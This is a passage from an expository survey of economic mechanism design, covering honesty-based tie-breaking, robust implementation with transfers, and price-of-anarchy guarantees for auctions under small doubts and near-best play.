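Unlike a designer who relies on fines, Ted can make revenge cost Joanna as much as he needs to by lowering one price. But he has to know roughly how vindictive she is. If he posted 60, −70 and 10 and she were even slightly vindictive, she would leave him with the cottage and make him pay 70.

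### Ties broken by honesty

The mechanism that Kartik and colleagues proposed in 2013 also depends on a tie, which the second player's slight preference for honesty breaks.

Their definition of this preference is deliberately weak. It requires a player to prefer the true message to a false one only when, whatever the others do, her own message never affects how good the outcome is for her. If she has anything at stake, however small, the definition doesn't restrict what she does.

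The designer also needs what Kartik and colleagues call *separable punishment*. Every outcome the rule might choose must have a substitute. In every state, the second player must like the substitute exactly as much as the original outcome, and the first player must like it less than the outcome the rule intends for that state. A large enough fine on the first player creates such a substitute. In an economy without money, the designer could take away all the first player's goods. With this condition, the mechanism can implement any social choice function for two or more players.

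A preference for honesty works even when nobody's preferences over outcomes depend on the state. Suppose a court wants a defendant to pay for the damage he caused, but only he and the plaintiff know how much he did. He always wants to pay less and she always wants to receive more, so no choice between outcomes can reveal the amount. Price and Choose doesn't help, since the same preferences lead to the same prices and the same choice. A preference for honesty can distinguish the cases because the honest report changes with the amount of damage.

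Kartik and colleagues argue that ties also weaken mechanisms that rely on players to discard weakly dominated messages, such as Abreu and Matsushima's for exact implementation. If such a mechanism implements a rule that violates a close relative of Maskin monotonicity, then in some state a player who expects everyone else to be truthful has another message that is just as good for her as the truth. If she knows how the others will play, dominance no longer gives her a reason to tell the truth.

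Near-best play affects the two ways of breaking a tie very differently. In Kartik and colleagues' mechanism, the designer cannot make a careless second player care more about honesty, and paying her for a true report would require knowing the truth. In Price and Choose, the first mover knows the chooser's values and has a reason to pay, so he turns the tie into a strict preference by giving up slightly more than ε(*k* − 1)/*k*. A taste for honesty in the chooser would not help him, because picking an option is not a statement that could be true or false.

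### Small doubts about the state

Echenique and Núñez show that their mechanism's outcome violates Maskin monotonicity. When A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and −1 to both players, the chooser takes A and pays 1. Now suppose that B becomes worth −2 to her. Buying A for 1 has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule would keep the price. But the chooser's average value drops from 0 to −2/3, and the first mover can now charge 5/3. (The working paper gives the new payment as 2/3, but the conclusion is the same.)

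The violation concerns only the payment. If an option at some price has not fallen in anyone's ranking, then the difference between each player's money value for it and for any other option has not decreased. The sum of these differences across players has not decreased either, so an efficient option remains efficient. The goal is therefore monotonic for a judge who does not care about the payment.

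The 2012 theorem on sequential mechanisms covers those with a finite or countable set of moves. In Price and Choose, a price can be any real number, so the theorem does not settle how the mechanism performs when information is slightly incomplete. Echenique and Núñez leave that question open. Sequential equilibrium also needs extending, because it derives beliefs by giving every move positive probability, which is impossible with a continuum of prices. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, extend the concept to games with infinitely many signals and actions.

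Relying on this gap in the theorem would be unwise, because if the rules required prices in whole cents, there would be countably many price lists, and some small doubt would then support a bad equilibrium. The bad outcome in the theorem's proof has never fallen in anyone's ranking, so in that equilibrium the players would still choose an efficient option and only the payment would be wrong.

### When the chooser knows her own values

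Under a private-value perturbation, a direct calculation shows that small doubts do little harm. Eccles and Wegner's result for two-stage mechanisms suggests the same, but their bound depends on the smallest positive loss from a wrong first move. With a continuum of prices there is no such minimum, since a price that is wrong by a cent costs only about a cent, and smaller errors cost even less.

Suppose Joanna knows her own values and Ted's information about them is wrong with probability η. Whatever her values are, she picks the best option for herself and gets at least her average. Let *B* be the most Ted could get from any possible Joanna when she gets at least her average, and let *w* be the least he could get at prices close to *p*\* for the Joanna he expects.

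By lowering the price of the efficient option very slightly, Ted can secure almost

(1 − η)(*M* − Avg<sub>2</sub>) + η*w*.

In equilibrium, suppose that the Joanna he expects picks an option with total value *T*. She gets at least Avg<sub>2</sub>, so Ted expects at most

(1 − η)(*T* − Avg<sub>2</sub>) + η*B*.

He would not accept less than he can secure, so the second amount must be at least as large as the first. This gives

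*M* − *T* ≤ (*B* − *w*)η/(1 − η).

The right-hand side goes to zero as η does. Once it is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best, the Joanna he expects chooses the efficient option in every equilibrium. The same bound limits how far her payoff can exceed her average, so the payment is also nearly right.

In the cottage example, suppose each option could be worth anything from 0 to 130 to Joanna. Then *B* is about 147, *w* is −10, and the gap is 20. If Ted is more than about 89% sure of his information, Joanna gets the cottage whenever that information is right. If he is 99% sure, she pays at most about $1,600 less than the exact price of $60,000.

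This argument is for two players. With three or more, the players in the middle have to predict what others will do after seeing earlier prices, and those prices might mislead them.

### When the prices tell her something

The calculation fails if Joanna is unsure of her own values and Ted's prices can change her mind about them. Suppose that a road may be built next to the cottage. Ted doesn't mind traffic but Joanna does:

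| Option | Worth to Ted | Worth to Joanna, no road | Worth to Joanna, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joanna has it | 0 | 130 | 60 |
| Ted has it | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| They share it | 30 | 80 | 30 |

Both have heard whether the road is coming, but if it is, there is a tiny chance that one of them has wrongly heard that it is not.

There is then an equilibrium in which they share the cottage when no road is coming. Ted charges Joanna 65 to have it to herself and 5 to share it, and offers her 70 to leave it to him. After the payments, she gets 65 from having it to herself, 75 from sharing and 70 from leaving it to Ted, so she chooses to share, and Ted ends up with 35.

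He could normally do better by charging her just under 60 for the whole cottage. But if he posts any other prices, Joanna concludes that he has heard about the road and that her own information is wrong. With a road, every option has a total value of 60, and she would pick one that she expected to leave her with at least 30. Ted would get at most 30, so he keeps to his original prices. (If he has in fact heard about the road, he posts prices that give him 30 whatever she picks.)

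The total value is then 110 instead of 130, however small the chance of an error. As in the sale at 14 or 10, the cause is what a player infers from an unexpected move. Joanna's inference also leads to a worse outcome than the theorem's bad equilibrium would, because the Kramers end up with the wrong option as well as the wrong payment.

The damage is limited, though. Ted can always guarantee himself 30, his average value. When he posts the prices Joanna expects, her information is almost certainly right, so she gets at least close to 70, her own average. Their combined payoff therefore can't fall much below 100, the average they would get by picking one of the three options at random.

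## 2009 to 2022: weaker guarantees that hold under both departures

In the road example, the Kramers could count on a combined payoff close to the average of their three options. A designer who can't assume that players are fully informed or that they play an exact equilibrium may have to settle for a similar guarantee. Economists and computer scientists have proved several stronger guarantees, but they require the designer to give up some control over the payments or accept an outcome that is only roughly right.

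### Payments that make honesty best

The oldest method comes from a 1961 article by Vickrey. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to Clara and 6 to David. Clara's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, which is David's bid. If she bids 10, she wins whenever the price is below 10 and loses whenever it is above, which is what she wants. Bidding her true value is therefore best for her whatever David knows or does, no matter how unsure they are about each other's values.

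Small errors also do little harm. If Clara's bid is within ε of her value, the error matters only when David's bid falls between her bid and her value, and it then costs her at most ε. If both bidders bid within ε of their values, the winner values the item at most 2ε less than the other bidder does.

The payments of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves extend this to any decision. Everyone reports a value for each option, the designer picks the option with the highest total, and each player pays the loss her presence causes the others. In the original cottage example, Joanna gets the cottage and pays 60, the value Ted loses by not getting it. She pays the same when Ted sets the prices in Price and Choose, but here Ted must not receive the money. If he did, he could report a value of 129 for the cottage and collect 129.

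The designer also has little control over the payments. In the sale at 14 or 10, the seller has no use for the item, so the buyer's payment cannot depend on its quality.

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose that Clara bids 0 and David bids 11. David wins and pays nothing, while Clara would have to pay 11 for an item worth 10 to her. Neither can do better, so the item goes to the wrong person even under full information and exact play. Both bids are weakly dominated, but near-best players have no reason to avoid them, since neither bid costs anything here. The auction therefore keeps partial implementation under both departures but never achieves full implementation. (If Clara bids honestly, David can still bid 9.99 out of spite. She wins, but pays 9.99 instead of 6.)

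Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, point out that full implementation comes "for free" with private values if honesty is strictly better than every other report. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), in *The robustness of robust implementation*, achieve this by occasionally replacing the auction with a lottery. In effect, with a small probability *r*, the designer picks one bidder and a price at random, and sells to that bidder if the bid is at least as high as the price. If prices range from 0 to 20, a bidder with value *v* who bids *b* loses at least

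*r*(*v* − *b*)²/80.

With *r* at 1/100, Clara's bid of 0 now costs her 0.0125 and David's bid of 11 costs him 0.003. These losses eliminate the bad equilibrium under exact play, but not if the bidders ignore losses of up to 0.02. To stop David from winning when they ignore losses of up to 0.05, the designer would have to use random prices about a quarter of the time.

Zhou (2025) shows that, with transfers, a designer who is unsure what players believe about each other does best with a mechanism in which the incentive to be honest doesn't depend on those beliefs. This generalizes an earlier result by Chung and Ely. But the best mechanism depends on the designer's aim. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris cite work by Smith on public goods and by Yamashita on trade between two people in which asking players about their beliefs improves on mechanisms of this kind.

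### When other people's information matters

Clara knows what the item is worth to her. If David had information about its quality, her value would depend on what he knew, and whether honesty was best for her would depend on what he did. Bergemann and Morris study how much of this dependence a designer can tolerate without assuming anything about the players' beliefs. They call a rule *robustly implementable* if some mechanism gives the right outcome whenever players choose messages that survive repeated deletion. Equivalently, every equilibrium must give the right outcome for every possible set of beliefs.

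In their main example, *n* neighbours decide on the size *x* of a public good, such as a park, which costs *x*²/2. Each has a private assessment θ<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1, and her utility is

(θ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> θ<sub>*j*</sub>)*x* + *t<sub>i</sub>*,

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the money she receives and γ measures how much the other neighbours' assessments matter to her. A generalized version of the Vickrey payments makes honesty best for anyone who expects the others to be honest, whatever their assessments are. If she expects them to report *r<sub>j</sub>* instead of θ<sub>*j*</sub>, her best report is

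*r<sub>i</sub>* = θ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (θ<sub>*j*</sub> − *r<sub>j</sub>*).

So she corrects for their errors. With three neighbours and γ = 0.3, she overstates her assessment by 0.06 if she thinks each of the others understates theirs by 0.1.

Let *s* = γ(*n* − 1), which is 0.6 here. If nobody else's report is wrong by more than *e*, her best report is wrong by at most *se*. No report can be wrong by more than 1, so the first round of deletion leaves errors of at most 0.6, the second leaves at most 0.36, and the tenth leaves at most about 0.006, and only the truth survives every round. Bergemann and Morris call the general version of this condition the *contraction property*.

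If *s* is 1 or more, no mechanism works. Suppose there are two neighbours and γ = 1. One possible type has an assessment of 0.2 and is sure that the other neighbour's is 0.8. Another has an assessment of 0.8 and is sure that the other neighbour's is 0.2. Both types value each unit of the park at 1, so they have the same preferences and the designer cannot induce them to behave differently.

Bergemann and Morris prove that strict incentives for honesty and the contraction property are together necessary and sufficient in a class of settings where a single number summarizes how everyone's information affects a player's preferences. Necessity also requires that each player's report can affect the outcome. In more general settings, the corresponding condition is *robust monotonicity*, which *Robust Implementation in General Mechanisms* shows is strictly stronger than Maskin monotonicity.

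### How a slope below one limits mistakes

The same reasoning covers near-best play. Suppose that each neighbour misses her best report by up to *m*. The largest error *e* that anyone can make then satisfies *e* ≤ *m* + *se*, and therefore

*e* ≤ *m*/(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.6, mistakes of 0.02 lead to reports that are wrong by at most 0.05.

To express this in terms of payoffs, note that missing the best report by *m* costs a neighbour (1 + *s*)*m*²/2. If she ignores losses up to ε, *m* can be as large as √(2ε/(1 + *s*)). The park is then the wrong size by at most (1 + *s*)*ne*, and the total surplus falls by half the square of that, or at most

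(1 + *s*)*n*²ε/(1 − *s*)².

For three neighbours, this gives the following limits:

| Slope *s* | Largest error in a report | Largest loss of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *m* | 9ε |
| 0.6 | 2.5*m* | 90ε |
| 0.9 | 10*m* | 1,710ε |

The limits hold whichever of their nearly best reports players choose, even if the selection is adversarial. They shrink to zero as ε does, but can be too loose to be useful when the slope is close to 1.

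### Turning doubts into near-best play

Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris show that, in a one-shot mechanism, we can treat a small doubt about the model as a small amount of carelessness. Suppose that everyone's payoffs are within η of those in the designer's model, and that this is common (1 − η)-belief. Let *B* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Any message that survives repeated deletion in the true situation then also survives in the model if players there ignore losses up to

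δ = 2η(1 + *B*).

In the park example with a slope of 0.6, *B* is less than 10. If η is 1 in 10,000, δ is at most 0.0022, so the neighbours lose at most about 0.2 in surplus, while the park can be worth up to 11.5 to them. If they are also careless, we must allow them to ignore larger losses, but the same calculation covers both departures. It would not work for a sequential mechanism, where an unexpected move can overturn a player's beliefs.

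Their main theorem covers settings that satisfy the contraction property and a few further conditions. In these settings, if honesty is better than any lie by an amount that depends only on the size of the lie, a mechanism that is optimal in the model remains nearly optimal in every situation close enough to the model. The designer need not know how the true situation differs from her model.

An auction shows what a designer gains by accepting a nearly optimal outcome. Suppose that each bidder's value consists of a private part plus a tiny amount that depends on what both bidders know. Earlier work by Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame implies that the designer can implement only trivial rules if honesty must be best for each bidder whatever the other knows. She can instead ignore the tiny amount and run a second-price auction. If this amount is at most κ, a bidder who avoids weakly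 dominated bids will bid between the private part and κ above it, so the auction loses less than κ in efficiency.

This is a weaker aim than virtual implementation, since the exactly efficient outcome may never occur. But very little can be implemented if exactness is required. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2010), in *Locally Robust Implementation and its Limits*, consider a planner who knows the players' beliefs well but not perfectly. They find that if values are interdependent and each player's information has several dimensions, even this planner generically cannot implement any regular allocation rule.

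Nearly optimal outcomes can be out of reach too. In another example from Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris, Rowena and Colin each have one of two types, and these are their values for a project:

| Rowena's value, Colin's value | Colin is type *l* | Colin is type *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena is type *u*** | 2, −1 | −2, 1 |
| **Rowena is type *d*** | −2, 1 | 2, −1 |

Rowena's type *u* likes the project more than her type *d* does if Colin is type *l*, but less if he is type *r*. Whether a report of *u* signals enthusiasm therefore depends on what she believes about Colin. Whatever the planner wants, for any mechanism there is some fixed probability of going ahead that does at least as well in the worst case, so asking Rowena and Colin for their types doesn't improve the worst case she can guarantee.

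### Weakening the response to other people's errors

A designer who knows a little about players' beliefs can allow more interdependence. Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, show that payments lead to a unique outcome if honest reporting is an equilibrium and each player's best report responds weakly enough to the others' reports. They use information about beliefs, such as the average type that players expect, to design payments that weaken these responses.

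Ollár and Penta (2022), in *Efficient Full Implementation via Transfers*, apply the idea to a park whose neighbours affect each other differently. Suppose each of three neighbours gives a weight of 0.9 to one neighbour's assessment and −0.7 to the other's, perhaps because she expects the first to look after the park and the second to crowd it. Under the earlier payments, she would correct for each neighbour's error separately, and in the worst case the corrections would add up to 1.6 times the size of the errors, so deletion would not eliminate the lies.

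Their *equal-externality transfers* make her payment depend on the average of the other two reports, with a weight of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If she expects both neighbours' assessments to have the same mean μ, she expects them to change her value by 0.9μ − 0.7μ = 0.2μ, which the average of honest reports cancels exactly. Her best report is then honest if she expects the others to be honest, and otherwise changes by only 0.2 per unit of their average error. The neighbours need not agree on the mean, and the designer need not know it. When the weights add up to the same total for everyone, such payments work if and only if that total lies between −1 and 1, and no other payments can do better.

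The assumption about means only needs to hold approximately. If each neighbour thought the two means differed by 0.05, her best report would shift by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. With a slope of 0.2, every report would then be wrong by at most 0.04/0.8 = 0.05.

Other payments also achieve full implementation but handle mistakes less well. In *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, the same two economists had proposed *loading transfers*, under which everyone responds to a single player, who responds to one of the others. If the total weight is 0.8 and that player misses her best report by *m*, her report can be wrong by 2.8*m*. Equal-externality transfers reduce this to 2.1*m*. Ollár and Penta prove that they are the least sensitive of all payments that achieve full implementation here, since no single player's mistake has an especially large effect. (They measure mistakes by the distance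 from the best report. The earlier formula converts this into a loss of payoff, with 1 + *s* replaced by the effect of a player's report on the size of the park.)

### A guaranteed share of the gains

Computer scientists often calculate how bad an equilibrium can be, rather than trying to remove bad equilibria. The *price of anarchy* of an auction is the lowest possible ratio of total welfare in equilibrium to the highest achievable welfare. Total welfare includes the seller's revenue, so for a single item it equals the winner's value.

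In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a short proof that welfare in every equilibrium is at least half the maximum. Let *V* be the highest value and *p* the winning bid.

1. The bidder with the highest value could bid *V*/2. If she won, she would get *V*/2. If she lost, the winning bid must already have been at least *V*/2, so *V*/2 − *p* is zero or less. In both cases, she would get at least *V*/2 − *p*.
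2. Any other bidder could bid half of his value and get at least zero.
3. In equilibrium, nobody does worse than they would with these bids. The bidders' payoffs therefore add up to at least *V*/2 − *p*.
4. The seller receives *p*, so total welfare is at least *V*/2.

The argument also works when bidders don't know each other's values, because each can consider bidding half of her own value without knowing whether it is the highest. We then take averages at every step, whether or not the values are independent.

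Now let each of *n* bidders fall short of her best payoff by up to ε. The sum in step 3 is smaller by at most *n*ε, so

welfare ≥ *V*/2 − *n*ε.

Small doubts about one's own value cost little more. Suppose that no value exceeds *v̄* and that each bidder's signal of her own value is wrong with probability η. Let her consider bidding half of what the signal indicates. When the signal is wrong, this can fall short of the payoff in step 1 or 2 by at most *v̄*. On average,

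welfare ≥ *V*/2 − *n*(ε + η*v̄*).

With two bidders who have values up to 20, receive signals that are wrong 1 time in 100, and ignore losses of 0.05, the guarantee falls by 0.5. The proof covers every near-equilibrium, including one in which bidders choose their bids out of spite.

A second-price auction has no such guarantee. If Clara bids 0 and David bids 11, David wins and pays nothing, while Clara would have to pay 11 to win. If the item were worth almost nothing to him, nearly all the welfare would be lost. In a first-price auction, David would pay the 11 he bid. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, note that the second-price auction can do well if nobody bids above their value, but a careless or spiteful bidder may do so.

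### Smooth mechanisms

Syrgkanis and Tardos generalize the proof. They call a mechanism *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, whatever the players are doing, each has some alternative action such that

sum of the payoffs from switching alone ≥ λ × (maximum welfare) − μ × (total payments).

A player's alternative may depend on everyone's values and on her own current action, but not on the others' current actions. If players can also withdraw at no cost, welfare in every equilibrium is at least λ/max(1, μ) times the maximum. Steps 1 and 2 show that the first-price auction is (½, 1)-smooth.

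With near-best play, the guarantee again falls by at most *n*ε. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) had already shown for a related class of games that guarantees proved in this way carry over to approximate equilibria.

The guarantee also extends to players with independent private types. A player who doesn't know the others' values can draw imaginary ones from the distributions she believes they follow, and consider the alternative action that would suit the imaginary values. This argument fails if her own value is correlated with the others', and Roughgarden (2014) notes in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* that no general extension exists for correlated preferences. The guarantee still holds for the first-price auction because the alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value.

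A better choice of alternative bid raises one half to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. The bidder with the highest value *V* bids at random between 0 and (1 − 1/*e*)*V*, with density 1/(*V* − *x*) at a bid of *x*. When she wins with that bid, she gets *V* − *x*, which cancels the density, so her expected payoff is at least (1 − 1/*e*)*V* − *p*. Syrgkanis and Tardos obtain these guarantees for independent values:

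| Mechanism | Guaranteed share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|
| First-price auction | 63% |
| Several first-price auctions at once, for items that are not complements | 63% |
| First-price auctions in sequence, for bidders who each want one item | 32% |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 50% |

The guarantee doesn't require players to reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues consider people who play the same auction repeatedly and, in the long run, do at least as well on average as they would have with any single fixed bid. Average welfare then meets the same guarantee in the one-shot auctions in the table.

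For a single first-price auction with correlated values, 63% is the best possible guarantee. For independent values, *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that the exact figure is 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%. Earlier work had placed it between 74.3% and 86.9%. In the worst case, one bidder has a known high value and faces many weaker bidders, none of whom matters much alone. She bids low enough that one of them sometimes wins. The proof characterizes the worst exact equilibrium instead of using smoothness, so it does not provide a version for near-best play.

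All these guarantees concern total welfare, so they don't help a designer who wants a particular rule with particular payments. In the sale at 14 or 10, giving the buyer the item for free would achieve the maximum welfare.
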